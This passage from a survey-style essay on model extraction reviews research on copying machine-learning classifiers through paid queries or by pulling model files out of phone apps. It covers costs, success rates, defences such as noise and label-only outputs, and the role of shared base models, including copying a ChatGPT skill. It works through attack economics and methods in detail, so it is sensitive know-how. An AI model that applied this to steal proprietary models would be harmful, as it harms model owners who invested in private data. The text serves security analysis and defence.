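Nobody seems to know how many deployed systems return probabilities. Grosse and colleagues planned to ask, but dropped the question when pilot tests showed it was too specific for a group with such varied systems.

### What researchers have tested

Oliynyk and colleagues sorted the 47 papers on image classifiers by what each attacker knows. The attacker may have data from the victim's own distribution, data on the same subject from elsewhere, unrelated data, or no real data. The victim may return labels, probabilities or explanations of its decisions, and the copy's architecture may or may not match the victim's. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations. They describe the attacker's capabilities by the query budget, and the attacker's goals by accuracy, agreement and transferability, which is the share of inputs designed to fool the copy that also fool the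 victim.

They argue that two attacks are comparable only if they belong to the same combination, because an attacker with the right photographs faces a different problem from one with none. By this standard, few attacks are comparable. No combination contains more than 11 of the 47 papers, more than half contain three or fewer, and a quarter are empty. For example, nobody had tested an attacker who receives explanations and has real images that don't come from the victim's distribution.

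Of the kinds of data an attacker might have, the least studied is data on the same subject as the target model's training data but from a different source, such as a rival clinic's own photographs of skin lesions. Oliynyk and colleagues think this may be the most practical case for image classifiers.

Published attacks have been tested on a much narrower range of models than companies deploy. All but two of the 47 papers attacked classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs, handwritten digits or small pictures of clothing. Only eight used CIFAR-100, and none attacked a vision transformer, a more recent type of image network. Results on easy benchmarks don't always carry over to harder ones. For example, one attack that queries the victim with random noise works on digit classifiers but fails on CIFAR-10. Only seven papers mention whether the victim started from pre-trained weights, although about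 half of the practitioners in Grosse and colleagues' survey build on someone else's model.

Real services are also harder to study. The provider can change the model during the experiment, and researchers may be unable to measure the copy's accuracy if they don't know exactly what the model is for. Copying a commercial model may infringe the owner's rights, even for research. Oliynyk and colleagues nevertheless recommend testing new attacks on real services and against current defences. They also want researchers to state what the attacker knows, report the copy's accuracy and its agreement with the victim, give the victim's own accuracy, and publish failures. Query counts should be judged against the difficulty of the task.

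These recommendations would make attacks easier to compare. Deciding whether an attack is worthwhile also requires estimating the cost of building the model from scratch, which Oliynyk and colleagues regard as an open problem. Published results may also understate the threat when an attacker wants only part of a model. In one experiment they cite, copies that learned only some of the victim's classes scored higher than copies that learned all of them with the same number of queries.

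### What practitioners fear and what they have seen

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with developers and security staff at 28 organisations, who were asked which attack on their models would hurt them most. Ten organisations chose poisoning (corrupting the training data) and six chose model stealing. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 lacked the tools to secure their models. Most of the organisations worked in security-sensitive fields and none was a start-up, so the typical company was probably less concerned.

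In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners about their most pressing security problems without suggesting any, and only one named model stealing. The researchers then described the attack and asked whether it was relevant. Those who considered it relevant mostly worried about losing intellectual property or helping a competitor. Among those who considered it irrelevant, thirteen said it didn't apply to their use of the model, seven said outsiders couldn't query the model, and three said they replaced their models too often for a copy to be worth much (a low $V_{\text{copy}}$ in the cost comparison).

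Newer evidence on practitioners' views is thin. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed only 12 professionals, some of whom they recruited at a conference in 2023. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the published policies of 264 AI vendors on reports of security flaws. Only 18% mentioned AI-specific risks, but nine of the ten policies that mentioned model extraction accepted reports of it. The vendors who have considered the problem evidently take it seriously, though some may also mean weight theft. Google's stated reason for accepting reports was that models contain intellectual property "such as their architecture or weights".

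There are few confirmed cases of small models being stolen. In the survey of 139 practitioners, 24 said that someone had circumvented their AI systems. Five described attacks specific to machine learning: three attempts to fool a model and two cases of poisoning. None described model stealing, although nine of the replies were too vague to classify.

It is possible to estimate how much this result rules out. Suppose that a share $r$ of organisations has suffered an extraction, and that each victim notices and reports it with probability $s$. If nobody in a random sample of 139 reports one, then with 95% confidence

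$$r\,s\;\le\;1-0.05^{1/139}\;\approx\;2.1\%$$

If victims always noticed, at most about 2% of organisations would have suffered an extraction. If they noticed one time in ten, the limit would be 21%, and at one time in fifty the survey would set no limit. The sample wasn't random either, so even these limits are rough. The true chance of noticing, $s$, may well be low. Copying a model doesn't change how it works, whereas poisoning makes it perform worse and fooling it causes visible mistakes. The attacker's queries can also look like those of ordinary customers. Grosse and colleagues tried to measure how likely practitioners were to notice attacks, but couldn't use the answers because they clustered so evenly around the middle of the scale.

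Public incident records have the same weakness. By March 2026 the AI Incident Database, a volunteer-run collection of harms involving AI, covered 1,366 distinct incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It relies on journalists, users and researchers to submit cases. Piao and colleagues linked 320 of its incidents to vendors in their study, and most involved harmful or misleading content, which is visible to people. The copying of an email filter sold by the security company Proofpoint, one of the few well-known extractions of a deployed classifier, became public because the researchers who did it disclosed it.

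The lack of cases is therefore weak evidence about how often extraction happens. It is somewhat better evidence against extraction that causes large, visible losses, because an owner who lost customers to a suspiciously similar product would have reason to investigate and complain. A company that quietly used a copy internally would probably leave no trace in either kind of record.

### How the form of the answer changes the threat

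A provider that has to accept outside queries can still limit how much each answer reveals, most simply by returning only the top answer. This makes the smallest models much harder to solve, but does little against an attacker with plenty of suitable data. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, a copy trained on top answers alone was 60.5% accurate, the same as one trained on full scores. The measure may not stop an attacker with no data either. Cheng and colleagues tested a newer data-free attack that uses only top answers. With 10 million queries, it produced a CIFAR-100 copy that was 72.6% accurate, while an older attack that used probabilities reached 58.7% with 200 million. When only the top answer is returned, honest customers also lose information they may need, for instance to pass uncertain cases to a human expert.

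Rounding the scores hurts those customers much less, and it interferes with attacks that solve for parameters. If the service rounds to two decimals, a reported 0.50 still places $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the quantity that an attacker needs from a logistic regression, between −0.02 and 0.02. A reported 0.99 only places it between 4.2 and 5.3, and a reported 1.00 sets no upper limit. The attacker then has to estimate the parameters from many imprecise equations. Rounding doesn't change the top answer, so an attacker who only wants labels for their own data can ignore it.

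A provider can also add noise. Caliber, the system that Wang and colleagues designed, does this only for accounts that the provider has flagged as suspicious. It adds a random number to each logit before the service computes its scores:

$$z'_k=z_k+\varepsilon_k,\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

The same amount of noise can ruin one model's accuracy and barely affect another's, so the provider measures $S$, the median gap between the model's two highest logits, on a set of test inputs. Accuracy falls along a predictable curve as $\sigma^2/S^2$ grows, so the provider can choose how much accuracy a flagged account should keep and calculate the noise needed. Across 25 combinations of image model and dataset, the resulting accuracy differed from the target by 1.1% on average.

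Wang and colleagues then trained copies on the noisy scores, with one query per image:

| CIFAR-100 accuracy | No noise | Victim keeps 95% | Victim keeps 85% | Victim keeps 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim, as a flagged account sees it | 64.0% | 60.7% | 54.3% | 47.2% |
| Copy, ResNet-56 | 59.7% | 57.8% | 54.2% | 49.3% |
| Copy, ResNet-110 (same as victim) | 61.0% | 59.5% | 55.1% | 50.2% |
| Copy, VGG-16 | 60.1% | 60.2% | 56.3% | 51.5% |

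At the strongest setting, the copies lose 9 to 11 percentage points, but the service loses almost 17. The noise hurts a customer more than a thief because the customer relies on each answer individually, while training a copy averages out the errors over thousands of answers. An honest customer flagged by mistake therefore gets worse answers than the thief's copy would give. Customers who use the full scores notice the noise even at mild settings. Wang and colleagues accept that providers can't reliably tell extraction from heavy legitimate use, and advise against using Caliber in safety-critical systems. They argue that degraded answers are gentler than a ban.

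An attacker can also reduce the noise by repeating each query $M$ times and averaging the answers, which cuts the variance to $\sigma^2/M$. With 16 repeats, the copy recovered to 60.4%, against 60.5% with no defence. At a tenth of a cent per query, the repeats would raise the bill for 25,000 images from $25 to $400, still far less than human labels would cost. The provider can respond by always giving the same noisy answer to the same input, which held the copy at 50.3% despite the repeats. Wang and colleagues concede that a determined attacker could get around this too, and describe Caliber as a way to make extraction more expensive, ideally combined with a query limit.

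Caliber looks stronger when the copy has less room to improve. Wang and colleagues used a language model's scores on 12,042 multiple-choice questions to train smaller models that had already learned much of the material. A model with 3 billion parameters gained 3.6 points when the scores had no added noise, but lost 1.3 points at Caliber's strongest setting.

MISLEADER, Cheng and colleagues' defence, applies to every user, so the provider doesn't have to identify attackers. It replaces the original model with three different networks and averages their answers. Each network learns to match the original on real inputs while giving answers that are hard for a simulated attacker to learn from. Honest users lose no accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the replacement scored 95.5% and the original 94.9%, but the provider has to run three networks for every query.

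The MISLEADER defence cut the accuracy of CIFAR-10 copies from 74–87% to 32–41% against the data-free attack that uses probabilities, but only from 69–85% to 60–71% against the one that uses only labels. The second result is the better guide to its value, because an attacker who receives probabilities can ignore them and use only the labels. These attacks also used 8 to 20 million synthetic queries, far more than most of the systems in Grosse and colleagues' survey would accept. For the more realistic attacker who has real images, Cheng and colleagues report that MISLEADER often beat earlier defences by more than 5%.

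## Copying a task-specific model for the work it does

A company that copies a rival's classifier to use or sell it wants a model that does the job for less than it would otherwise cost. The architecture of a small model is rarely worth stealing, because good architectures are free to download. But a competitor may lack the information that went into training the model.

Some owners trained their models on records that nobody else can get. *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment* (2025), a paper on copying models that write radiology reports, calls such models valuable because medical data is scarce and privacy rules protect it.

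Other owners paid experts to label their data, or have let customers correct the model for years. Each time a user moves a message out of the spam folder, the filter's owner gets a free label for a message the filter got wrong. No public model contains this information, but it shapes the deployed model's answers, so anyone who collects enough of them gets some of it. Customer feedback loses its value fastest, because a copy can reflect only the corrections made before the copying.

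### An object recogniser and a diagnostic classifier

The cost inequality gives opposite results for a model that recognises everyday objects and one that diagnoses disease. Suppose an online shop wants to sort its product photographs, and a group of clinics with 50,000 scans of its own wants a model like the one a hospital sells access to. In the table below, the shop's costs use the Amazon and Google prices given earlier, and the other figures are invented. The table leaves out legal risk. It also leaves out the cost of training, which is about the same whether the labels come from people or from a victim model.

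| Option | Worth to the buyer | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop: download an open-weight recogniser | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Shop: have a general-purpose model label 50,000 images | $20,000 | $19 | $19,981 |
| Shop: copy a commercial recogniser with 50,000 queries | $20,000 | $50 | $19,950 |
| Clinics: pay experts $5 a scan for labels | $400,000 | $250,000 | $150,000 |
| Clinics: license the hospital's model | $400,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
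| Clinics: copy it with their own scans at $0.50 a query | $350,000 | $25,000 | $325,000 |

For the shop, copying is the worst option even before counting the risk of a lawsuit. Copying leaves the clinics $175,000 better off than building their own model, even though the copy is a little worse. If getting caught would cost them $2 million, copying still beats building as long as the chance of getting caught is below 8.75%, but it beats licensing only if that chance is below 1.25%. A hospital that refuses to license its model at any price therefore makes copying more attractive.

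The clinics' advantage depends on having scans. An outsider would have to use other images, and several early experiments measured how well that works.

### What the early attacks cost and produced

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, copied four image classifiers by sending them photographs from general collections. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, copied four text models using sentences from Wikipedia or random strings of words. Both the original models and the copies started from BERT, a public language model. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, targeted the translation services of Google, Bing and Systran. The models and prices are now out of date, but the results still show the kinds of task for which an outsider can copy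 a model.

| Victim's task | Queries | Price of queries | Victim's score | Copy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, 256 classes | 60,000 | $60–120 | 78.8% | 75.4% |
| Bird species, 200 classes | 60,000 | $60–120 | 76.5% | 68.0% |
| Indoor scenes, 67 classes | 60,000 | $60–120 | 74.9% | 66.5% |
| Diabetic eye disease, 5 grades | 60,000 | $60–120 | 58.1% | 47.7% |
| Positive or negative sentences | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 91.4% |
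| Whether one sentence follows from another | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 77.8% |
| Finding an answer in a passage | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 F1 | 86.1 F1 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | 66.8% |
| Yes-or-no questions, more queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | 72.7% |
| English to German, Google | 4.5 million | $12,803 | 32.0 BLEU | 31.5 BLEU |
| English to German, Bing | 4.5 million | $6,000 | 32.9 BLEU | 32.4 BLEU |

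F1 gives partial credit for an answer that shares words with the correct one, and BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one. Both run from 0 to 100. The image rows show the copies made with photographs from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories. Their costs are based on the $1 to $2 per thousand queries that commercial services charged at the time. The text rows show the copies made with Wikipedia text.

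The bird result is the most surprising. ImageNet's categories matched only 2 of the 200 species, yet the copy identified 68% of the test birds. Presumably the victim's probabilities for other animals revealed which colours and shapes it associated with each species. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) points out that the attack assumes a service that always returns its full list of probabilities, an attacker with unlimited computing power, and a good public network to start from. When the object recogniser returned only its top answer, the copy reached only 0.76 to 0.84 times the original accuracy. Hiding the probabilities is therefore more useful against an attacker with unrelated images than against one with the right images, who loses almost nothing. It did little to protect Krishna and colleagues' text classifiers, whose copies lost less than a percentage point.

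The eye-disease copy's accuracy is 0.82 times the victim's, but this overstates its quality because the test set contains equal numbers of all five grades, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. After subtracting the accuracy of guessing from both scores, the copy has about 73% of the victim's skill, compared with 96% for the copy of the object recogniser. *Knockoff Nets* also includes a method that learns which categories of photograph to send. It improved the bird copy by up to 4.5 points when the photographs came from outside the victim's training data, but with ImageNet photographs it lowered the eye copy's accuracy to 44.6%. The eye-disease model was therefore the hardest to copy without suitable data, and it would also be the most expensive to build legitimately.

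Orekondy and colleagues also tried copying a real service that reports facial characteristics. With $30 of queries, they got copies that performed 76% to 82% as well as the service. The service returns nothing useful for other pictures, so they had to send photographs of faces, which are easy to find, unlike retinal scans.

Random words worked well on some text tasks. A sentiment model copied with them alone was 90.1% accurate. Judging whether one sentence follows from another was harder. With ten times the usual number of queries, about 3.9 million, the Wikipedia-based copy reached 79.3%, at a cost of roughly $3,900. A model trained on a tenth of the real dataset, 39,270 correctly labeled sentence pairs, reached 81.9% with about a hundredth as many examples.

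Copying looked like the best bargain in translation. Wallace and colleagues sent Google about 640 million characters of English text, or just over 100 million words. At 10 cents a word, human translators would have cost more than $10 million, compared with $12,803 for Google. They also found that a copy could learn faster from a victim's translations than the victim had learned from human ones, probably because machine translations are simpler. This makes copying a better deal than it is under the labelling-oracle argument, where the victim's answers are no better than labels bought elsewhere.

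Even so, an attacker could have trained a German system on human translations instead, because the public collection that supplied the English sentences already included them. Nepali shows more clearly what a company's private investment can be worth. Google's Nepali-to-English system scored 22.1 BLEU, while the best public system scored 15.1. Wallace and colleagues produced a copy that scored 22.0, using about two million Nepali sentences that anyone could collect from the web.

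### Newer attacks on medical and control models

Researchers have recently tried to overcome the outsider's main handicap, the lack of suitable data. Zhuang (2025), in *AI Model Stealing under Realistic Threat Models*, a dissertation from an industry programme at Bosch, studied medical models and control policies, both of which matter to the company. A control policy uses sensor values to determine a machine's next action, for example how to cool a data centre. An outsider who can query one may not know which combinations of sensor values occur in practice, and can waste most of their queries on impossible situations. Zhuang developed a method of copying such policies without access to the machinery they control. He also developed a method that uses a public image generator and gradually revises the prompt to bring the generated images closer to the victim's training data.

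*Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment* describes an attack on models that write reports from X-rays. Earlier attacks on medical models targeted classifiers and didn't work on models that write reports. The new attack starts with everyday photographs and adds adversarial noise, small calculated changes to the pixels, to reduce the difference between the photographs and X-rays. The attacker then trains the copy on the victim model's reports. In tests on two radiology datasets, IU X-RAY and MIMIC-CXR, the attacker used no medical data.

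This makes $C_{\text{data}}$ much smaller for the training stage, but an attacker with no medical data can't tell whether the copy is any good. A report can be fluent and still miss a tumour. To find out how often that happens, the attacker needs scans with trustworthy diagnoses, and so does any customer considering buying the copy. A rival in the same business already has such scans, and is therefore still the more plausible thief. Data-free methods probably matter most for models whose output an outsider can check easily.

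### A narrow skill from a large model

An attacker can copy a single skill from a large model into a small one. In *Model Leeching* (2023), Birch, Hackett and colleagues did this with ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo, then a leading general model, copying its ability to find the answer to a question in a given passage. They put about 100,000 questions from SQuAD, a public dataset, into a fixed template that instructed the model to reply with the exact answer and the sentence containing it. About a sixth of the requests failed, leaving 83,335 usable replies. The queries took 48 hours and cost $50.

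They trained several much smaller public language models on the replies. The best copy gave exactly the correct answer 75% of the time, compared with 74% for ChatGPT, and matched ChatGPT's answer exactly 73% of the time. It had none of ChatGPT's other abilities, such as writing essays or programs. Economically, this is copying a task-specific model, because the attacker pays for one skill and the billions spent on the rest of ChatGPT don't affect the copy's cost or value.

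Birch and colleagues estimate that human labels for the same data would have cost $3,600. But SQuAD comes with free human answers, and models trained directly on those did about as well as the copies. A specialist model could do even better. The BERT-based victim in Krishna and colleagues' experiment, trained on the same dataset four years earlier, gave the exact answer 83.9% of the time, though the comparison is rough because the two groups used different test questions. This theft would therefore have been pointless as a business decision. Using a large model as a cheap labelling service in this way makes sense for someone who has plenty of unlabelled documents of a kind for which no public answers exist, such as insurance claims. The method has become more attractive as general models have improved.

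### When the file is already on the attacker's phone

Many task-specific models run on the user's device, where they work without an internet connection and keep personal data off the company's servers. This requires the company to give every user a copy of the model. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. In 41% of these, the developers had not encrypted the models.

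Sun and colleagues also tested encrypted models. An app has to decrypt its model before using it, so the readable version exists in the phone's memory for a while. The researchers analysed 82 models, got the app to use the model in 29 cases, and recovered 18. (They give the success rate as 66%, though 18 out of 29 is 62%.) Most of the failures had mundane causes, such as loan apps that required a local bank account before scanning a face. Developers often share models, and the 18 recovered ones appeared in 347 apps.

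Later measurements broadly agree that simple protection fails often, but not always:

- *NeuroDeX* (2025) reports that DeMistify, an automated tool for taking models out of apps and reusing them, got 82.73% of the models to run.
- Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *THEMIS*, built a tool that takes a model out of an app, adds a hidden ownership mark and puts it back. It succeeded on 327 of 403 apps from Google Play, including ones for recognising skin cancer and banknotes. In a pilot study, though, Sun and colleagues' method failed on nearly half of the encrypted models.
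- Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, collected 1,137 model files from Apple's operating systems and devices. They classed 368 as having readable parameters, by a test that they describe as an upper bound.

Someone who can read a model's parameters may still be unable to run it. Agyemang and colleagues could turn only 155 of the 855 compiled models they examined into a form that standard software would load, and these include copies of the same model from different devices. A survey of AI on phones, also titled *SoK* (2026), likewise distinguishes reaching a model from recovering it, and attributes much of the difficulty to custom encryption and non-standard AI frameworks. Even a working model can be worthless to whoever copies it. One that predicts when to finish charging an iPhone is of little use to anyone but Apple. A text-message filter could be useful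 more widely, but the ones that Agyemang and colleagues tested labelled 8 or 9 out of 10 handmade phishing messages as ordinary transactional messages.

A thief who can recover the complete file and knows what form of input the model expects doesn't need to query it. They have the original model, with no loss of accuracy, and $C_{\text{data}}$ and $C_{\text{queries}}$ are zero. Sun and colleagues estimate that stealing a face-recognition model could save $772,040 in development: $9,000 for labels, $38,040 for storage and computing, and $725,000 for five engineers working for a year. The team size is a guess, but if it is roughly right, labels are a tiny part of the total. A thief who copies the model through queries saves the cost of labels but still needs people to train and test the copy. Taking the file avoids nearly all of the development cost.

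Buying is the more realistic alternative for most app developers. Sun and colleagues found that Face++, a Chinese vendor, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year to license its models for offline use. A thief who would otherwise have paid that fee saves it every year. But a stolen file is identical to the original, so an owner who gets hold of the thief's app can prove the theft by comparing the files. Someone who copies a model by querying it mostly avoids this risk.

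Where encryption does protect the file, an attacker can still query the model by running the app on their own phone. The survey of phone AI describes attacks that train substitute models on the recorded answers. Conditions for these attacks are unusually good because the queries are free and the owner of a model that works offline has little opportunity to count them.

### When a general model will do the job

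The main objection to copying specialised models is that general models have overtaken them. A cheap model from Google, or a free open-weight one, can do a classifier's job on request, so there is little reason to copy the classifier. This objection seems decisive for most of the tasks in the table of early attacks. Small models used to be much cheaper to run, but even that advantage has weakened. The custom model in Amazon's example costs about $180 a day for 440,000 images, while Google's small general model would cost about $165 for the same number at the promotional price given earlier.

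Some jobs still need a small model for speed or privacy. Agyemang and colleagues found that Apple's text-message filters took 13 to 52 milliseconds per message on a simulated iPhone, without using a network. A large model on a distant server is unlikely to match that reliably. But a developer who needs a small model can train one on a general model's answers, preferably those of an open-weight model whose licence permits it. These needs therefore seldom justify copying a competitor's specialised model.

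The objection fails when the right answer depends on something the general model could not have learned. A bank's fraud model learned from which payments later turned out to be fraudulent, and a factory's inspection model learned from which parts later broke. Nobody, however intelligent, can determine these outcomes from the payment or the photograph alone. Control policies are similar, since the right action depends on how a particular machine responds. It is less clear whether the objection fails for medical images. A general model may read a common type of scan well enough, so the clinics in the earlier example should test one before they consider copying a model illegally. A general model is least likely to be good enough for rare diseases and unusual equipment, where little public data exists.

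The same private information can make a model less useful to anyone else. A fraud model reflects one bank's customers and the tricks criminals used against that bank, and an inspection model may be useless in a factory with different cameras. $V_{\text{copy}}$ is highest when the training data is private but the task is common to many companies. Reading identity cards and checking that a live person is in front of the camera are two such tasks. Large collections of identity documents are hard to get legally, while banks, lenders and medical apps all need the same checks. Sun and colleagues found liveness detection in 872 of their 1,468 apps, and 81 of those apps shared a single vendor's model. Vendors also ship these models to phones, so a thief can often take the most valuable task-specific models without sending a query.

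## Copying a specialised model built on a public foundation model

Many companies build a specialised model by fine-tuning a public one, so an attacker who downloads the same public model has less left to copy. But stealing the specialised model is also less worthwhile, because anyone can fine-tune the public one themselves.

### How much of the model is secret

The cheapest way to adapt a public model is linear probing, in which the owner leaves the base unchanged and trains only a new final layer. Take ViT-L/16, a public image model of a type called a vision transformer. It turns an image $x$ into an embedding $h(x)$, a list of 1,024 numbers, and the new layer computes one logit for each class:

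$$z_i=w_i\cdot h(x)+b_i$$

For ten classes, the owner trains 10,250 parameters (1,024 × 10 + 10) on top of about 303 million that anyone can download, so roughly one parameter in 30,000 is private.

If the API returns exact probabilities and the attacker knows the base, they can solve for this layer directly. They compute $h(x)$ on their own computer, and each answer then gives nine linear equations:

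$$\log\frac{p_i}{p_{10}}=(w_i-w_{10})\cdot h(x)+(b_i-b_{10}),\qquad i=1,\dots,9$$

There are 9 × 1,025 = 9,225 unknown differences, so 1,025 sufficiently varied images are enough to find them. These differences determine every probability the model returns. This is Tramèr and colleagues' attack on logistic regression, with an embedding as the input. At a tenth of a cent per query, it would cost about a dollar. The attack is less exact if the model returns rounded scores, and it doesn't work if the model returns only hard labels.

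In full fine-tuning, the owner continues training all 303 million parameters. No short list of equations describes the result, although the parameters start from public values and usually stay fairly close to them.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) falls in between. It keeps each large matrix $W$ of the base and adds the product of two thin ones:

$$W'=W+UV$$

Here $W$ has $d$ rows and $d$ columns, $U$ has only $r$ columns, and $V$ has only $r$ rows.

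With $d=1{,}024$ and $r=4$, the pair $U$, $V$ has 8,192 numbers, while $W$ has over a million. Together, the pairs form an adapter, a small file that works only with its base model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes LoRA as the standard way to customise large language models.

### Seven victims and four starting points

Raj, Varma and Arora (2024) argue in *Examining the Threat Landscape* that building on a foundation model makes a classifier easier to steal. The seven models they targeted were four ResNets, an older type of image network, and three vision transformers. The ResNets were pre-trained on 1.2 million photographs and the transformers on 14 million. The researchers adapted each model to CIFAR-10, to Indoor-67 (67 kinds of indoor scene) and to Caltech-256 (256 kinds of object).

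The attacker sent 5,000 random ImageNet photographs and received only hard labels. These queries would cost $5 at Amazon's prices. The researchers tried four public models as starting points for the copy: ResNet-34, ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16 and a ViT-B/16 from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. The table shows the results for copies that started from ViT-L/16, where both the target model and the copy used linear probing.

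| Victim | Victim's accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Copy's accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Agreement, CIFAR-10 | Agreement, Indoor-67 | Agreement, Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.74% | 82.97% | 73.20% | 40.22% | 46.23% |
| ResNet-34 | 81.96% | 88.92% | 77.85% | 39.63% | 52.39% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.24% | 81.17% | 71.56% | 44.70% | 44.80% |
| ResNet-101 | 84.64% | 83.92% | 75.39% | 36.72% | 56.75% |
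| ViT-S/16 | 86.38% | 90.49% | 82.31% | 49.70% | 54.22% |
| ViT-B/16 | 94.12% | 93.79% | 91.10% | 46.79% | 54.72% |
| ViT-L/16 | 97.61% | 94.53% | 94.28% | 60.52% | 62.94% |

Raj and colleagues suggest that the larger transformers get most of their ability to classify images from the public base model. Before any fine-tuning, these models' embeddings of CIFAR-10 photographs already form separate clusters for cats, lorries and other classes, so the private layer adds little for the attacker to learn.

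How closely a copy agrees with the victim model also depends on the pre-trained model the attacker starts from. Copies of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 reached 77.12% agreement when built on CLIP and 64.53% when built on ResNet-34. For the indoor-scene ViT-B/16, agreement was 46.79% with ViT-L/16 and 25.44% with ResNet-34. But a better base did not always help, and on Indoor-67 and Caltech-256, copies of some smaller victims did at least as well when built on ResNet-34 as when built on transformers. Oliynyk and colleagues want researchers to list pre-trained models among the attacker's resources, which seems right given differences of this size.

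### Easier to steal, or just more accurate?

The headline comparison is 94.28% agreement for ViT-L/16 against 73.20% for ResNet-18. But the ResNet-18 victim was wrong on almost a fifth of the test images, and a copy has trouble agreeing with mistakes that it has no reason to repeat. Suppose that victim and copy, with accuracies $a_v$ and $a_c$, make their mistakes independently and spread them evenly over the nine wrong answers. They would then agree on a share

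$$a_v\,a_c+\frac{(1-a_v)(1-a_c)}{9}$$

of the test images. This gives 67.4% for ResNet-18 and 92.3% for ViT-L/16, a gap of 25 points. The measured gap is 21. So the difference in agreement is no bigger than the accuracies alone would produce. (The calculation takes the copy's accuracy as given, and the shared base may be part of the reason why that is higher too.)

Comparing victims of about equal accuracy is a fairer test. Raj and colleagues also fully fine-tuned six of the victims, all except ViT-L/16, and attacked them the same way. Each cell below gives the victim's accuracy, then the copy's agreement with the victim.

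| Fully fine-tuned victim | CIFAR-10 | Indoor-67 | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 97.41% / 93.96% | 78.73% / 41.42% | 81.39% / 52.78% |
| ResNet-101 | 98.42% / 93.10% | 82.61% / 49.48% | 88.70% / 61.67% |
| ViT-S/16 | 98.33% / 94.01% | 87.01% / 55.97% | 93.44% / 62.25% |
| ViT-B/16 | 98.33% / 91.06% | 86.19% / 53.96% | 95.14% / 56.98% |

On CIFAR-10, the difference in how easily the models can be copied disappears. On Caltech-256, the copy agreed with ResNet-101 more often than with ViT-B/16. The transformers still look easier to copy than ResNet-101 only on Indoor-67, by 4 to 7 points, and they were also about 4 points more accurate there.

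Raj and colleagues interpret the full fine-tuning results as confirming their claim, and warn that owners must choose between accuracy and protection from theft. I don't think their numbers support that as general advice. An owner who picked a ResNet would gain no protection on CIFAR-10 after full fine-tuning. With linear probing, the owner would be selling a classifier that is wrong six to eight times as often as ViT-L/16.

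The number of private parameters is also a poor predictor of how hard a model is to copy. The ViT-L/16 victim for indoor scenes had only 1,025 × 67 = 68,675 private parameters, and the attacker used the same base, but the copy was 59.03% accurate, compared with 87.39% for the victim. Five thousand hard labels on mostly irrelevant photographs didn't contain enough information to match the victim's accuracy.

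### What the exact base adds

An attacker may do better with the victim's own base than with a larger one. ViT-S/16 has 22 million parameters, a fourteenth as many as ViT-L/16. But against the linear-probed ViT-S/16 victim for indoor scenes, a copy built on ViT-S/16 reached 58.73% agreement, and one built on ViT-L/16 reached 49.70%. The same was true on the other two datasets, by 7 points on Caltech-256 and 2 on CIFAR-10. (For ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10 the larger base did better, but the two experiments list different accuracies for that victim, so they aren't comparable.)

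The advantage can be much larger with LoRA. In *StolenLoRA*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025) adapted a ViT-Base model to five image tasks and copied each adapted model with 10,000 queries. One attack used the *Knockoff Nets* method with photographs from a collection of 3 million web images. Their own attack needed only the names of the classes. A language model wrote descriptions of each class, and an image generator turned them into pictures. The attacker mainly queried the victim with pictures that the copy classified with low confidence or assigned to a class other than the intended one.

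| Task | Victim's accuracy | Web photographs, same base | Web photographs, different base | Generated pictures, same base | Generated pictures, different base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 88.09% | 70.95% | 6.77% | 73.23% | 50.14% |
| Indoor scenes | 85.52% | 79.18% | 41.79% | 82.61% | 65.07% |
| Flowers | 98.66% | 76.24% | 14.16% | 87.46% | 61.16% |

These differences overstate the value of having the same base, because the two bases weren't equally good. The victim's base was trained on ImageNet-21K, which has 14 million images, while the substitute base was trained on the smaller ImageNet-1K by filling in missing parts of pictures. An attacker with a different but equally strong base would presumably lose less. Hiding the probabilities also helps the owner somewhat. When the victim returned only hard labels, a simpler version of the generated-picture attack fell from 75.35%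 to 67.00% on birds with the same base.

There is a theoretical reason to expect an advantage from the identical base. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise earlier work showing that, under suitable conditions, training on a model's outputs moves a copy with the same starting parameters towards that model. A simplified version goes as follows. Let the victim's parameters be $\theta_0+\delta$, where $\theta_0$ is the public base and $\delta$ is a small private change. The victim's output on $x$ then differs from the base's by about $J(x)\,\delta$, where $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. A copy that starts at $\theta_0$ and takes one small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference moves by

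$$\Delta=\eta\,J(x)^{\top}J(x)\,\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta=\eta\,\lVert J(x)\,\delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

To this approximation, the step never points away from the private change, whatever the input. A copy with another base has no such guarantee.

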